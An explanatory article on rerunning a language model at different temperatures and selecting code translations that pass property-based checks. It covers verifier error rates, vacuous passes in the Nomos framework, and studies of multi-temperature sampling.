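# Searching over sampling parameters to make a language model meet programmatic specifications, and the risk of selecting the best-scoring output

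## What sampling, temperature and a checkable specification are

A large language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, usually drawing each piece at random from a set of likely candidates. The same request can therefore produce a different text on each run, so a user can run the model several times and keep the best result. A script can do this automatically by rerunning the model under slightly different settings, usually a different temperature (a number that controls how random the drawing is), and checking each output against a list of conditions, such as whether a program compiles. The script stops at the first output that meets all the conditions. If it reaches a fixed number of attempts without finding one, it keeps the output that broke the fewest conditions. In *Automatically Testing Functional Properties of Code Translation Models*, Eniser, Wüstholz and Christakis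 (2023) describe this procedure for translating programs from one programming language into another.

Each condition on the list is a property, which is a statement that a program can check about one output or several related outputs. The properties together make up the specification. A violation is a test on which a property fails, and an output passes if the checks find no violations. A passing output may still be wrong, because the checks cover only what somebody thought to check.

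### One function, two translations

Here is a small Java function that returns the largest number in a list.

```java
static int largest(int[] a) {
    int best = Integer.MIN_VALUE;
    for (int x : a) {
        if (x > best) best = x;
    }
    return best;
}
```

It starts from the smallest number a Java integer can hold, −2147483648, and replaces it whenever it meets something larger. For an empty list the loop never runs, and the function returns −2147483648. A faithful Python translation does the same:

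```python
def largest(a):
    best = -2147483648
    for x in a:
        if x > best:
            best = x
    return best
```

A model might also produce this, which many programmers would find more natural:

```python
def largest(a):
    best = a[0]
    for x in a:
        if x > best:
            best = x
    return best
```

The `a[0]` translation starts from the first element of the list. Its answer matches Java's on any list with at least one number. An empty list has no first element, so the Python program stops with an error, whereas the Java program returns a number.

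Mistakes of this sort occur in practice. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) read ten model-written programs that passed the standard tests of two programming benchmarks but failed a more thorough set. One program could not handle an empty list.

### From scores to a program

Models work in tokens, which are short chunks of text: a word, part of a word, a bracket. At every step the model computes a raw score for each token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the temperature T divides the scores before that happens:

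P(token i) = exp(score i / T) / Σ exp(score j / T), with the sum running over every token j in the vocabulary.

The two Python translations diverge right after `best =`. Suppose only three tokens have a real chance of coming next, with invented scores of 2, 1 and 0.

| Next token | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `-` (leads to the faithful translation) | 2 | 86.7% | 66.5% | 50.6% |
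| `a` (leads to the `a[0]` translation) | 1 | 11.7% | 24.5% | 30.7% |
| `0` (leads to a program that also fails on all-negative lists) | 0 | 1.6% | 9.0% | 18.6% |

Temperature changes the relative probabilities of the tokens but not their order. If the top two tokens' logits differ by 1, the top token is 7.4 times as likely as the second at T = 0.5 and 1.6 times as likely at T = 2. As T approaches zero, nearly all the probability moves to the top token. The formula would divide by zero at T = 0, so in practice that setting means "always take the top token".

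That rule is greedy decoding. Sampling instead draws a token at random according to the probabilities, appends it, and recomputes the scores before drawing the next. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling*). This product falls quickly as the text gets longer. If the top token has a 99% chance at each of 60 steps, the text made only of top tokens appears in just 55% of runs. One unlikely draw can also change the rest of the program. For example, once `a` has been drawn after `best =`, the obvious continuation is `[0]`. This is why one prompt yields several programs.

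Greedy decoding cannot look ahead, so it can miss the most probable text. Suppose the first token is either X, with probability 60%, or Y, with probability 40%, and the best continuation has probability 50% after X and 90% after Y. Greedy decoding picks X and produces a text with probability 30%, although the best text beginning with Y has probability 36%. Beam search reduces this problem by keeping several unfinished texts at once. With a beam of width k, it extends each of the k texts with its k most probable next tokens, then keeps the k most probable of the k × k candidates. A beam search of width 1 is the same as greedy decoding.

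But more probable text is not necessarily a better program. Austin, Odena and colleagues found in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2021) that beam search solved fewer programming tasks than sampling at any temperature they tried, because it often produced code that repeated the same lines endlessly. Their models are old, so this result may not hold for current ones.

Setting the temperature to 0 does not guarantee the same program every time. *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (2023) found that ChatGPT's programs varied less at a temperature of 0 than at the default of 1, but still differed. The cause is unsettled; possible causes include rounding in floating-point arithmetic and the way some models route work among their internal parts.

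The other, newer complication is that some current models do not let the user change the temperature. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5 return an error if a request sets temperature to anything but its default. In the OpenAI forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a user posted a similar error from gpt-5-nano, which accepted only the value 1, while another post listed temperature as adjustable on gpt-5-chat-latest. When the temperature is fixed, a caller can still repeat the prompt and use whatever variation results, or change something else, such as the wording.

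### Why code suits automatic checking

Rerunning a model is only useful if good outputs can be told from bad ones with little effort. This is hard for essays, since readers disagree about quality. Code has what He and colleagues call an objective notion of correctness, which is that the program has to run and meet the specification. A computer can test this thousands of times.

Austin and colleagues sampled 80 programs at temperature 0.5 for each of a set of short Python tasks, then ran each program against its task's three tests. About 17% of the individual programs from their largest model passed, but for roughly 60% of the tasks at least one of the 80 passed, and often only one or two did. Without the tests, nobody would have known which of the 80 to pick.

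Running the code was also a much better test of correctness than comparing its text with a reference solution. Austin and colleagues found little correlation between passing the tests and BLEU, a score for overlap in wording. Renaming the variables in a correct program can greatly reduce the overlap without changing what the program does.

Another advantage of translation over writing code from a description is that the original program can supply the expected answers. A tester can run the Java version of `largest` on the lists [3, 9, 4], [7] and [−5, −2], get 9, 7 and −2, and check that the Python returns the same. Both translations pass this test. They also pass a check that the Python has as many loops and conditionals as the Java, one of each. The `a[0]` translation fails only if the tester also includes the empty list.

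Unit tests, which run code on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected ones, share this limit. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) points out that they treat the program as a black box. They cover less than a proof checker does, and they can accept wrong programs and reject right ones. One task that Austin and colleagues used asks for a function that removes the first and last occurrence of a character from a string. Every sampled solution they inspected deleted all the occurrences instead, but passed because no test string contained the character more than twice.

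### Verifier, false-accept rate, precision and coverage

A verifier is anything that accepts, rejects or scores an output, such as a set of properties, unit tests, a proof checker, or a second language model acting as judge. Stroebl and colleagues use "oracle" only for verifiers such as proof checkers, whose acceptance guarantees that the proof is correct. Unit tests and judge models are imperfect verifiers because they can accept incorrect outputs.

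Take 100 outputs from some model, 20 of them correct, and an imperfect verifier that sorts them like this (the numbers are made up):

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Wrong outputs | 12 | 68 | 80 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The false-accept rate is the probability that the verifier accepts a wrong output. Here it is 12 out of 80, or 15%. Precision is the share of accepted outputs that are correct, which is 18 out of 30, or 60%. So 40% of accepted outputs are wrong, even though the verifier rejects 85% of wrong outputs. This happens because wrong outputs outnumber correct ones four to one, so accepting just 15% of them adds 12 wrong outputs to the 18 correct ones.

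If a better model produces 80 correct outputs and 20 wrong ones, and the verifier's rates stay the same, the verifier accepts 72 correct outputs and 3 wrong ones, and precision rises to 96%. The false-accept rate alone therefore doesn't determine how far to trust a passing output. That also depends on how often the model is right and how often the verifier accepts correct outputs.

Coverage is the probability that at least one of N outputs is correct, whether or not that output is selected, so it does not depend on the verifier. If each output is correct with probability p, independently of the others, coverage is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For the model in the table, p is 0.2, so ten outputs give a coverage of 89%.

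That formula overestimates coverage when some tasks are much harder than others. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an example with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on 128 mathematics problems. The model's average solve rate is 27% per try, which would give 96% coverage at ten tries if all the problems were equally hard. The solve rates Iyengar measured for each problem give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems and extra tries on those add little. High coverage also does not mean that the right answer gets picked. With many more samples, coverage on these problems reaches 98%, while the accuracy of a majority vote among the answers stays near 43%.

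"False positive rate" refers to two different quantities in this literature, and papers do not always specify which. Iyengar uses it for the probability that a wrong output is accepted, which is the false-accept rate. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) uses it the same way and reports that a buggy unit-test verifier accepted 55.7% of a set of wrong programs. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) instead uses it for the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, or one minus precision. Experts reviewed 216 program repairs that had passed the tests but differed from the reference solution, and rejected 4, a rate of 1.85%. This figure does not show how many wrong repairs the tests caught.

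Comparing 55.7% with 1.85% would be meaningless. The first figure comes from a set of programs that were all wrong, so every program the verifier accepted was wrong. In the made-up table above, the same verifier has a "false positive rate" of 15% or 40%, depending on the definition. From here on, "false-accept rate" means the share of wrong outputs that the verifier accepts, and "one minus precision" means the share of accepted outputs that are wrong.

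### Where the method comes from

The search grew out of property-based testing, a way of testing software in which an engineer states a property that should hold for every input, rather than the expected answer for each one, and a program generates inputs to try to violate it. Eniser and colleagues extended Nomos, an open-source framework for testing machine-learning models in this way, to models that translate code. They first tested the models themselves, running four of them against 38 properties and finding thousands of violations. A developer can use these violations to judge how good a model is, and they might help to repair it, though Eniser and colleagues note that repair could be costly.

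Someone with one Java function to translate wants one good translation. They have little use for a verdict on the model's general quality and usually can't retrain it. Eniser and colleagues saw that the same tests could be used to find a good translation. Their search translates the function, tests the result, changes the temperature a little and tries again, without changing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Other researchers had already constrained models during generation, for example with a grammar that the output must obey. The search instead treats translation as an optimisation problem and looks for the output that violates the fewest properties. The user then selects the output with the same checks that are supposed to show it is good.

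## How properties are written and violations counted

*Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (Christakis, Eniser and colleagues, 2022) introduced Nomos, a language for specifying what a machine-learning model should do. A Nomos property has three parts: a precondition that restricts the inputs, a block of Python code that then calls the model one or more times, and a postcondition that should be true afterwards. Only the postcondition can refer to the model's outputs.

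Here is a property for translating Java into Python, adapted from a Java-to-C++ example by Eniser and colleagues:

```
input java;
output python;
{
    python = transpile(java, "java", "py")
}
ensures numConditionals(python, "py") == numConditionals(java, "java");
```

`transpile` calls the model. The `ensures` line is the postcondition, which requires the translation to have as many conditionals as the original. There is no precondition, so any Java program can serve as input. Both the faithful translation of `largest` and the `a[0]` translation pass.

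Properties like this are syntactic, which means that a program can check them by reading the code without running it. They are cheap, but they can reject good code. The following translation returns the right answer for every list, including the empty one, and still violates the property because it contains no conditional at all:

```python
def largest(a):
    return max(a, default=-2147483648)
```

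Compilation matters more to a user. If the Java program compiles, the translation should too. A C++ compiler checks both grammar and types, but for Python, Eniser and colleagues check only that the program parses, meaning its grammar is valid. A missing colon therefore violates the property, but a misspelt variable name does not, because that error appears only when the line runs.

The property closest to correctness compares return values:

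```
input java;
requires compiles(java, "java");
output python;
{
    python = transpile(java, "java", "py")
}
ensures compiles(python, "py")
    ==> retValues(python, "py") == retValues(java, "java");
```

`retValues` runs a program on a set of inputs and collects the results. Eniser and colleagues took their inputs from the test suites of 545 solved LeetCode problems (short programming exercises). Each problem has about ten tests, which may not include the empty list that exposes the `a[0]` translation.

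The property contains two conditions about compiling, and Nomos treats them differently. If the Java program does not compile, the `requires` line is false, and Nomos picks another program without counting a test. The Python condition comes before the arrow `==>`, which means "if ... then". If the Python does not compile, the "if" part is false, which makes the whole statement true, so Nomos counts a pass for the return-values property. This does no harm as long as the specification also includes the compilation property, which the translation will fail.

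### Comparing several runs of the model

Each property above can be checked with one run of the model, but others need more. In an example from Christakis and colleagues, a bank's credit model that refuses someone a loan should refuse again if the person's income then falls. This is a 2-safety property, because finding a violation requires comparing two decisions. In general, finding a violation of a k-safety property requires comparing k runs, and k can be large. One of their properties, for a simulated moon lander, compares ten landings from one starting position with ten from an easier position, so k is 20.

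Nomos checks such properties by metamorphic testing, which Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed in *Metamorphic Testing* for programs whose answers are hard to verify. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a large network. Checking that no shorter path exists may be as hard as the original problem. But if every link works in both directions, the distance from x to y must equal the distance from y to x. A tester can swap the two points and run the program again. If the distances differ, the program has a bug, even though the tester doesn't know the right distance.

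The method misses mistakes that affect both runs equally. A program that doubled every distance would pass the swap test each time.

For code translation, Eniser and colleagues rename a parameter, which doesn't change what the function does. In `largest`, for example, `a` could become `values` throughout. The model translates both versions. If only one translation compiles, the model has made an avoidable mistake, because it translated an equivalent program into code that compiles.

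A single run can't show whether the model could have done better. Suppose a Java program uses a library function with no counterpart in Python. The translation may fail however good the model is, and under a single-run property that failure would count as a violation. Under the two-run property, both translations probably fail, so the harness reports no violation. This is a sensible way to judge a model, but it is less helpful to someone who needs a working translation, because a program that doesn't run is useless even if the model couldn't have done better.

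### The test harness

Nomos turns each property into a test harness, a Python program that runs the tests. For the renamed-parameter properties, the harness picks a Java program at random, renames one of its parameters and checks the precondition. If the precondition fails, the harness picks again. Otherwise it sends both programs to the model, evaluates the postcondition and records a pass or a violation. It continues until it has used up the test budget. Eniser and colleagues tested whole models with a budget of 500 tests for each single-run property and 2,500 for each of the others. Single-run properties can be tested only on the 545 original programs, so more tests would mostly have repeated earlier ones.

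Some violations still repeat. For each violation, the harness computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the random choices that produced the inputs, and it counts violations with the same hash as one.

The harness also caches the model's answers, so it reuses the stored translation of any program it has already sent. Eniser and colleagues added the cache mainly because model queries are expensive, but it also prevents inconsistent answers from a model that samples at random. This consistency is essential in a search, where many properties apply to the same user's program and, without the cache, each could check a different translation. One translation might pass the compilation property and another the return-values property, with no single translation having passed both. The cache must treat a new temperature as a new query, though, or the search would keep getting the old translation.

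### What testing found in four models

The harness runs five checks on the unchanged program and after each of seven transformations. The checks cover the number of parameters, the number of conditionals, the number of loops, whether the program compiles, and its return values. The transformations are renaming a parameter, adding a parameter, adding a conditional, adding a loop, removing a loop, replacing a branch condition, and merging two functions into one. This would give 40 testing properties, but there are 38 because the harness doesn't check return values after removing a loop or replacing a condition, either of which can change what the program computes.

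Eniser and colleagues ran three code models, TransCoder, TransCoder-IR and DOBF, as specialised translators, and also tested StarCoder, a general code model. All four date from 2020 to 2023, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current models.

| Model and target language | Violated properties, beam size 1 (of 38) | Of these, syntactic (of 24) | Violated properties, beam size 3 (of 38) | Total violations, beam size 1 | Total violations, beam size 3 |
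|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransCoder, C++ | 27 | 13 | 20 | 8,663 | 1,035 |
| TransCoder-IR, C++ | 30 | 16 | 25 | 8,603 | 2,326 |
| TransCoder, Python | 30 | 16 | 27 | 5,777 | 2,240 |
| DOBF, Python | 31 | 17 | 26 | 5,564 | 2,535 |
| StarCoder, Python | 37 | 23 | 31 | 11,213 | 6,611 |

A property counts as violated if even one test fails, so the number of violated properties makes the syntactic ones look harder to satisfy than they were. For the three specialised models, no syntactic property failed in more than 9% of tests, and for C++ none reached 1%. The compilation and return-value properties were much harder to satisfy, and at beam size 1 every model violated all 14 of them.

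StarCoder is the exception on syntax. When the harness added a conditional to the Java program, StarCoder's translation had no more conditionals than before in 86% of tests. Eniser and colleagues don't explore why. The added conditional doesn't affect the program's results, so StarCoder may have left it out. If so, many of these violations are good translations.

The improvement at beam size 3 may also come from how violations are counted. With three candidate translations per query, a two-run property has nine possible pairs, and the harness reports a violation only if all nine fail. Eniser and colleagues take the lower counts as confirmation that a wider beam can improve translations, but this rule would lower the counts even if the model's first choice were no better.

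### How the search properties assign blame

If two translations disagree, a tester has found a problem with the model, whichever translation is wrong. But a user searching for a good translation of one program needs to know whether that program's translation is the wrong one. If the model translates `largest` correctly but mistranslates the renamed variant, the search should keep the correct translation.

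Eniser and colleagues therefore wrote 24 properties for the search. Each has the form "if the model succeeds on the variant, it must also succeed on the user's program". The variant must be at least as hard to translate as the original, where "harder" means that it contains extra code. If the model succeeds on the harder program and fails on the easier one, the failure is in the translation that the user wants. The rule excludes variants with a loop removed, which would be easier, and merged functions, which need a second program. Four of the five remaining transformations are paired with all five checks. The fifth, replacing a branch condition, is paired with every check except return values, which brings the total to 24.

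Christakis and colleagues had already used this form for images: if a model recognises a blurred digit, it should also recognise the sharp one.

The standard of comparison changes as well. The testing property for a renamed parameter compares the two translations with each other. The search property compares each translation with its own Java source. Suppose that the inputs include the empty list, that a crash counts as different from a returned number, and that two crashes count as equal. The return-values properties then give these results:

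| Translation of `largest` | Translation of the renamed variant | Two-run testing property | Search property | Single-run property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Faithful | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Faithful | First-element version | Violation | Pass | Pass |
| `a[0]` | Faithful | Violation | Violation | Violation |
| `a[0]` | First-element version | Pass | Pass | Violation |

The search property accepts the faithful translation in the second row, which the testing property would have rejected. But it also accepts the incorrect `a[0]` translation in the last row.

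### Vacuous passes

In that last row, the variant's translation crashes on the empty list, so the "if" part of the search property is false. The property then passes vacuously, meaning that it passes whatever the translation of `largest` does.

The same thing can happen with code that doesn't parse. Suppose the model forgets a colon:

```python
def largest(a):
    best = -2147483648
    for x in a
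        if x > best:
            best = x
    return best
```

The search property for compilation is "if the variant's translation compiles, this one must compile". If the model omits the colon in the variant too, the property passes. The return-values property also passes, because it applies only when both translations compile. The syntactic properties don't detect the error if the missing colon affects the counts in both translations equally. If the model makes this mistake in every variant the harness tries, all 24 properties pass, and the search returns a program that Python can't run.

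Trying many variants may not solve the problem, because the same model is translating nearly the same code at the same temperature, so its mistakes tend to repeat. If the failures were independent, 50 variants that each had a 90% chance of failing would all fail only 0.5% of the time. Eniser and colleagues ran their tests at a temperature of 0.1. At that setting, if the model's score for `a` were one point above its score for `-` after `best =`, it would begin the faithful translation about once in 22,000 draws. Renaming a parameter might change the scores a little, but there is no particular reason for the change to favor a translation that handles the empty list. The search properties are therefore good at catching slips that the model makes on one version of a program and avoids on another, but poor at catching mistakes that it makes every time.

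The testing results give a rough idea of how common repeated mistakes were. At beam size 1, TransCoder's C++ translations compiled but returned wrong values in 51% of the single-run tests. After the harness renamed a parameter, the translations of the original and the renamed variant both compiled but returned different values in 8% of tests. A wrong translation can violate the search property only if the variant's translation is right, which means the two must return different values. So a comparison with one renamed variant could have caught at most 8 of those 51 percentage points, or about one wrong translation in six. For TransCoder-IR, the translations returned wrong values in 47% of tests and differed after renaming in 19%, so the limit is about two in five.

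These limits are approximate. The published rates count duplicate violations once but divide by all the tests, so the 8% and 19% could be too low. Other variants produced more disagreement. With an added conditional, TransCoder's two translations returned different values in 45% of tests. The search uses many variants, so it would catch more than a single renaming does. It also ran on translations into Python, where the rates may differ. Eniser and colleagues do not report how many of the passes in their search were vacuous.

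Engineers who verify hardware have dealt with vacuous passes since the 1990s. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010) gives the example of a property that requires every request to eventually get an acknowledgment. A system that never receives a request satisfies this property vacuously. The paper cites researchers at IBM who found that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment. The method for detecting such passes also applies to code translation, though the 20% figure can't be carried over. For a simple "if ... then" property, an engineer can replace the "then" part with a statement that is always false and run the check again. If the property still passes, its "if" part was never true.

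A harness could also stop counting these tests as passes. QuickCheck, a property-testing library for the programming language Haskell, discards a test when the "if" part is false, as it does when a precondition fails, according to its source code on Hackage, Haskell's package archive. Nomos users can't get this effect by moving the condition into the precondition, because the condition concerns the model's output and preconditions can't refer to outputs. The harness would have to count the tests with a false "if" part separately. A result of "no violations in 50 tests, 50 of them vacuous" would at least show the user that the property had checked nothing.

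Discarding vacuous tests still wouldn't reveal whether the translation is right. For that, the specification needs two of the single-run properties from the testing set:

- If the Java program compiles, the Python translation must compile.
- If both compile, they must return the same values on the test inputs.

The compilation property catches the missing colon. The return-values property catches the `a[0]` translation if the inputs include the empty list. Both are necessary because a translation that doesn't compile satisfies the return-values property. Neither property depends on a variant, so a mistake that the model repeats in every translation still counts as a violation, and every violation is attributed to the user's program. The two properties add little computation because the cache already holds the translation and the search already needs the Java program's return values.

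The disadvantage, which led Eniser and colleagues to compare runs, is that the model may never produce a translation that compiles and returns the right values, for example if the Java program relies on a library function that Python lacks. The search would then use its whole budget and return a translation with violations. A user who has to run the program is better off knowing about the violations than receiving the same translation reported as having none.

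## What changing the temperature does to the output

When a translation violates a property, the search changes the temperature and runs the model again. The starting temperature affects how different the next translation is likely to be. The table uses the invented scores from the `largest` example, in which `-` leads to the faithful translation and `a` to the `a[0]` translation.

| Next token | Score | T = 0.1 | T = 0.7 | T = 1.2 |
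|---|---|---|---|---|
| `-` | 2 | 99.995% | 77.1% | 61.6% |
| `a` | 1 | 0.005% | 18.5% | 26.8% |
| `0` | 0 | 0.0000002% | 4.4% | 11.6% |

At a temperature of 0.1, the model behaves almost like greedy decoding. At 1.2, it picks something other than the top token more than a third of the time. Going from 0.1 to 0.2 makes `a` about 150 times as likely, while going from 1.1 to 1.2 only raises its probability from 25.7% to 26.8%. So a search that changes the temperature in equal steps affects close decisions like this one a great deal near zero and very little at higher temperatures.

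Most tokens in a program are easy to predict, such as the colon at the end of `for x in a:`. Suppose a 100-token program consists entirely of such tokens, and at each step the only alternative to the right token has a logit 5 points lower. The right token then has a 99.92% chance of being drawn at T = 0.7 and a 98.47% chance at T = 1.2. This small difference compounds because the model has to draw the right token 100 times in a row. It does so in 92% of runs at T = 0.7, 21% at T = 1.2, and practically all at T = 0.1.

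Some slips in a real program are harmless, such as using a different variable name throughout, but others stop it from compiling. *UniPar* (Bitan, Kadosh et al., 2025) used GPT-4o-mini and LLaMA-3.3-70B-Instruct to translate programs between ordinary serial code and two systems for parallel programming, CUDA and OpenMP, at temperatures of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. The lowest temperature gave the highest and steadiest share of translations that compiled. Temperature mattered most when the models could write long outputs, which is consistent with the arithmetic. The comparison covered only compilation, so it doesn't show that the translations were also more often correct.

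### One attempt or many

A low temperature reduces errors on routine tokens, but it also makes the model keep choosing its top-scoring token at close decisions, even when that token is wrong. Both effects appear in a hypothetical program with 100 routine tokens like those above and one open choice between tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0, where any error on a routine token makes the program fail. The right choice is the top-scoring token on an easy task and the second on a hard one.

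| Chance of at least one correct program | T = 0.1 | T = 0.7 | T = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task, one attempt | 100% | 71% | 13% |
| Hard task, one attempt | 0.005% | 17% | 6% |
| Average, one attempt | 50% | 44% | 9% |
| Easy task, ten attempts | 100% | 100% | 76% |
| Hard task, ten attempts | 0.05% | 85% | 45% |
| Average, ten attempts | 50% | 92% | 60% |

A temperature of 0.1 is the best on average with one attempt but the worst with ten, because all ten attempts at the hard task make the same mistake. At 0.7, the model gets the easy task wrong fairly often, but it has nine more tries, and it now has a real chance of solving the hard one. Results get worse again at 1.2, because errors on routine tokens ruin most of the programs.

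Austin and colleagues found this pattern in 2021 with a 137-billion-parameter model on short Python tasks. The model solved more tasks at lower temperatures when it had one try, but higher temperatures gave better results within ten tries.

### Spreading attempts over several temperatures

If some tasks need a low temperature and others a high one, sampling at several temperatures might solve more of them than sampling at one. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025) tested this in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, using four open Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They drew 1,024 answers to every question at each temperature from 0.1 to 1.2, in steps of 0.1, plus a single answer at 0. They compared the questions that a model solved at least once at T = 0.6 with those it solved at least once at any temperature.

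The second total was higher for every model on every benchmark, by an average of 7.3 percentage points. The gains below are averages over the four models, calculated from the published scores.

| Benchmark | Subject | Questions | Gain in points | Gain in questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 30 | 10.0 | 3 |
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 30 | 7.5 | 2.3 |
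| MATH500 (hardest level) | Mathematics | 134 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Programming | 175 | 5.7 | 10 |
| Hi-ToM | Tracking what characters in a story believe | 200 | 10.1 | 20.3 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that models solve easy questions at every temperature, but which hard questions they solve depends on the temperature. The average accuracy of a single answer was nearly the same at all temperatures, so these newer models show little of the low-temperature advantage that Austin and colleagues saw with one sample.

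Polaris-4B-Preview is a version of the 4-billion-parameter model with further training by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Over all temperatures from 0 to 1.4, the original model solved 27 of the 30 AIME 2025 questions, as many as Polaris solved at 1.4 alone.

The 7.3-point difference doesn't isolate the effect of temperature, because the multi-temperature total uses 12,289 answers per question and the T = 0.6 total uses 1,024. More answers would solve more questions even if temperature had no effect. Suppose a model gets a hard question right once in 1,000 tries at every temperature. A batch of 1,024 answers then has a 36% chance of containing no right answer. About four out of twelve batches would contain none by chance, so the question would seem solvable at some temperatures and not at others.

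In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, the difference between temperatures could be due to chance. An AIME question asks how many zeros the function sin(7π sin 5x) has between 0 and 2π. The 4-billion-parameter model solved it in 2 of 1,024 attempts at T = 0.7 and in none at T = 0.9. The two successful answers used reasoning that appeared in none of the T = 0.9 answers. But if the success rate were the same at both temperatures, two successes would both occur at the same temperature half the time.

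Austin and colleagues saw the same kind of luck when they ran their models on the original and hand-edited versions of 100 programming tasks. For 38 tasks, a model solved only one of the two versions, and for nine of those tasks the versions were identical.

Wu and colleagues ran one fairer comparison. They drew 13,312 answers per question from the 4-billion-parameter model on AIME 2025, all at T = 0.7, slightly more than the multi-temperature total. The extra answers matched the correct result on more questions, but AIME answers are whole numbers that a model can guess. Wu and colleagues therefore used GPT-5 to compare the reasoning behind correct answers to rarely solved questions with human-written solutions. None of the new successes passed this check. After filtering, going from 1,024 to 13,312 answers solved no additional questions, whereas using other temperatures added 6.67 points.

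This is better evidence for a real temperature effect, but 6.67 points on a 30-question exam is only two questions. If extra answers were equally useful at any temperature and two more questions were solved, multi-temperature sampling would have solved both about one time in four. The result also covers only one model and one exam, and it depends on GPT-5's judgment of which answers were guesses. In the main comparison, the same model gained four questions on the same exam over a T = 0.6 baseline. Half of that gain apparently came from using 0.6 rather than 0.7 as the baseline, or from luck.

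The totals also assume perfect selection, because Wu and colleagues checked the answers against known solutions or, for programs, a large set of private tests. In practice, a verifier has to find the right answer. If 12 of 12,289 answers are right, a verifier with a false-accept rate of 1% would also accept about 120 wrong ones. The model's own confidence is little help. On easy questions, correct answers tended to have lower entropy, meaning the model was more certain about each next token. But on a hard question where two of 1,024 answers were correct, those two did not reliably have lower entropy than the wrong ones.

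### What this means for a small search

Few users will draw 12,000 translations of one function. Wu and colleagues found that, at small sample counts, splitting the samples among temperatures gave about the same coverage as drawing them all at any single temperature. Differences appeared only as the number of samples grew.

For a single task, splitting the attempts can't beat the best fixed temperature. Suppose independent attempts succeed with probability p at one temperature and q at another. If a search makes half of its N attempts at each, the probability that all of them fail is

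(1 − p)^(N/2) × (1 − q)^(N/2).

Splitting N attempts between two temperatures always gives a probability of total failure between those of making all N at one temperature or the other. In the hard task above, at least one of ten attempts succeeds 85% of the time at 0.7 and 45% at 1.2. With five attempts at each temperature, at least one succeeds 71% of the time.

Splitting tries between two temperatures can solve more tasks than using only one when the tasks need different temperatures. Say the model solves task A once in 100 tries at a low temperature and never at a high one, and the reverse is true for task B. With 300 tries per task at either temperature, the model has a 95% chance of solving one task and no chance of solving the other. With 150 tries at each temperature, it has a 78% chance of solving each task. Someone with one function to translate usually doesn't know which kind of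 task it is, so varying the temperature hedges against a bad choice.

Eniser and colleagues did not include a fixed-temperature baseline in their search experiment, so it is still unclear whether the hedge is better than repeating a sensible temperature for code translation. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that very low temperatures are a poor use of repeated attempts. They found that the model could also produce its low-temperature answers at higher temperatures, and they dropped temperatures 0.1 to 0.3 from a version of their method that uses less compute.

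That version also stops generating answers to a question once the answers at each temperature agree closely and the most common answer is the same at every temperature. Together, the two changes cut computation by 27% to 46%, depending on the model, with little loss of coverage on most benchmarks.

### The best temperature depends on the task and the model

Bitan and colleagues' result favours low temperatures for code that has to compile. Lee, Kim and colleagues found that higher temperatures worked better for code security in *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods for the Security of Code LLMs* (2025). Tuning the temperature raised the share of secure outputs from 80.86% to 87.65% for CodeGen2 16B, the model with the best results. They argue that near-deterministic generation repeats insecure patterns common in the training data, while more random sampling produces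 secure patterns that are rarer there. If they are right, this resembles the hard task above, in which the most likely token is wrong.

The best setting also differs between models. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (Chan and Cotterell, 2026) tested six models on working out a hidden Python function from examples of its inputs and outputs. It tried four prompts at six temperatures between 0.7 and 1.3, with about 100 problems for each combination. No prompt was best for every model. Across the combinations, accuracy varied by 18 percentage points for Ministral-8B, which got less accurate at temperatures above 1.1, by 15 points for Llama3.2-3B, which did worst with the shortest prompt, and by 7 to 12 points for the other four models.

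These ranges probably overstate what tuning can achieve. Chan and Cotterell warn that differences of a few points are within sampling noise. If a model's true accuracy is 20%, its score on 100 problems has a standard error of 4 points, so the best of 24 combinations probably leads partly by luck. Anyone who tunes a temperature this way should measure the result on problems not used for tuning. Chan and Cotterell did this for their main results, and leaving out the tuning problems changed no score by more than 0.7 points.

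Even with one model and one kind of task, the best setting can change from problem to problem. In *Piloting Copilot and Codex*, Döderlein, Khelladi and colleagues (2022) varied the prompt and temperature for two early code assistants. They reported one-shot success rates of up to 79.27%, compared with 22.44% for Codex at its default settings. But the best combination of temperature, prompt and number of solutions differed by problem. This supports searching anew on each problem, provided that the checks can detect success.

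### Other settings a search can vary

**Top-p** limits which tokens the model can draw. The sampler keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least p, drops the rest and rescales what is left. In the table at the start of this section, a top-p of 0.8 at T = 1.2 keeps `-` and `a`, which together have 88.4%, and removes `0`. Rescaling gives `-` a 69.7% chance and `a` a 30.3% chance. A top-p of 0.6 leaves only `-`, which is the same as greedy decoding despite the high temperature. A search that raises the temperature while top-p is low may therefore get the same program again. Bitan and colleagues found that varying top-p made no significant difference to their translations. A related setting, top-k, keeps a fixed number of tokens instead.

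Beam size gives a parameter search fewer candidates to check, because beam search involves no random draws. Apart from rounding effects, a given beam size returns the same candidates on every run, so the parameter search has to change the beam size to get new ones.

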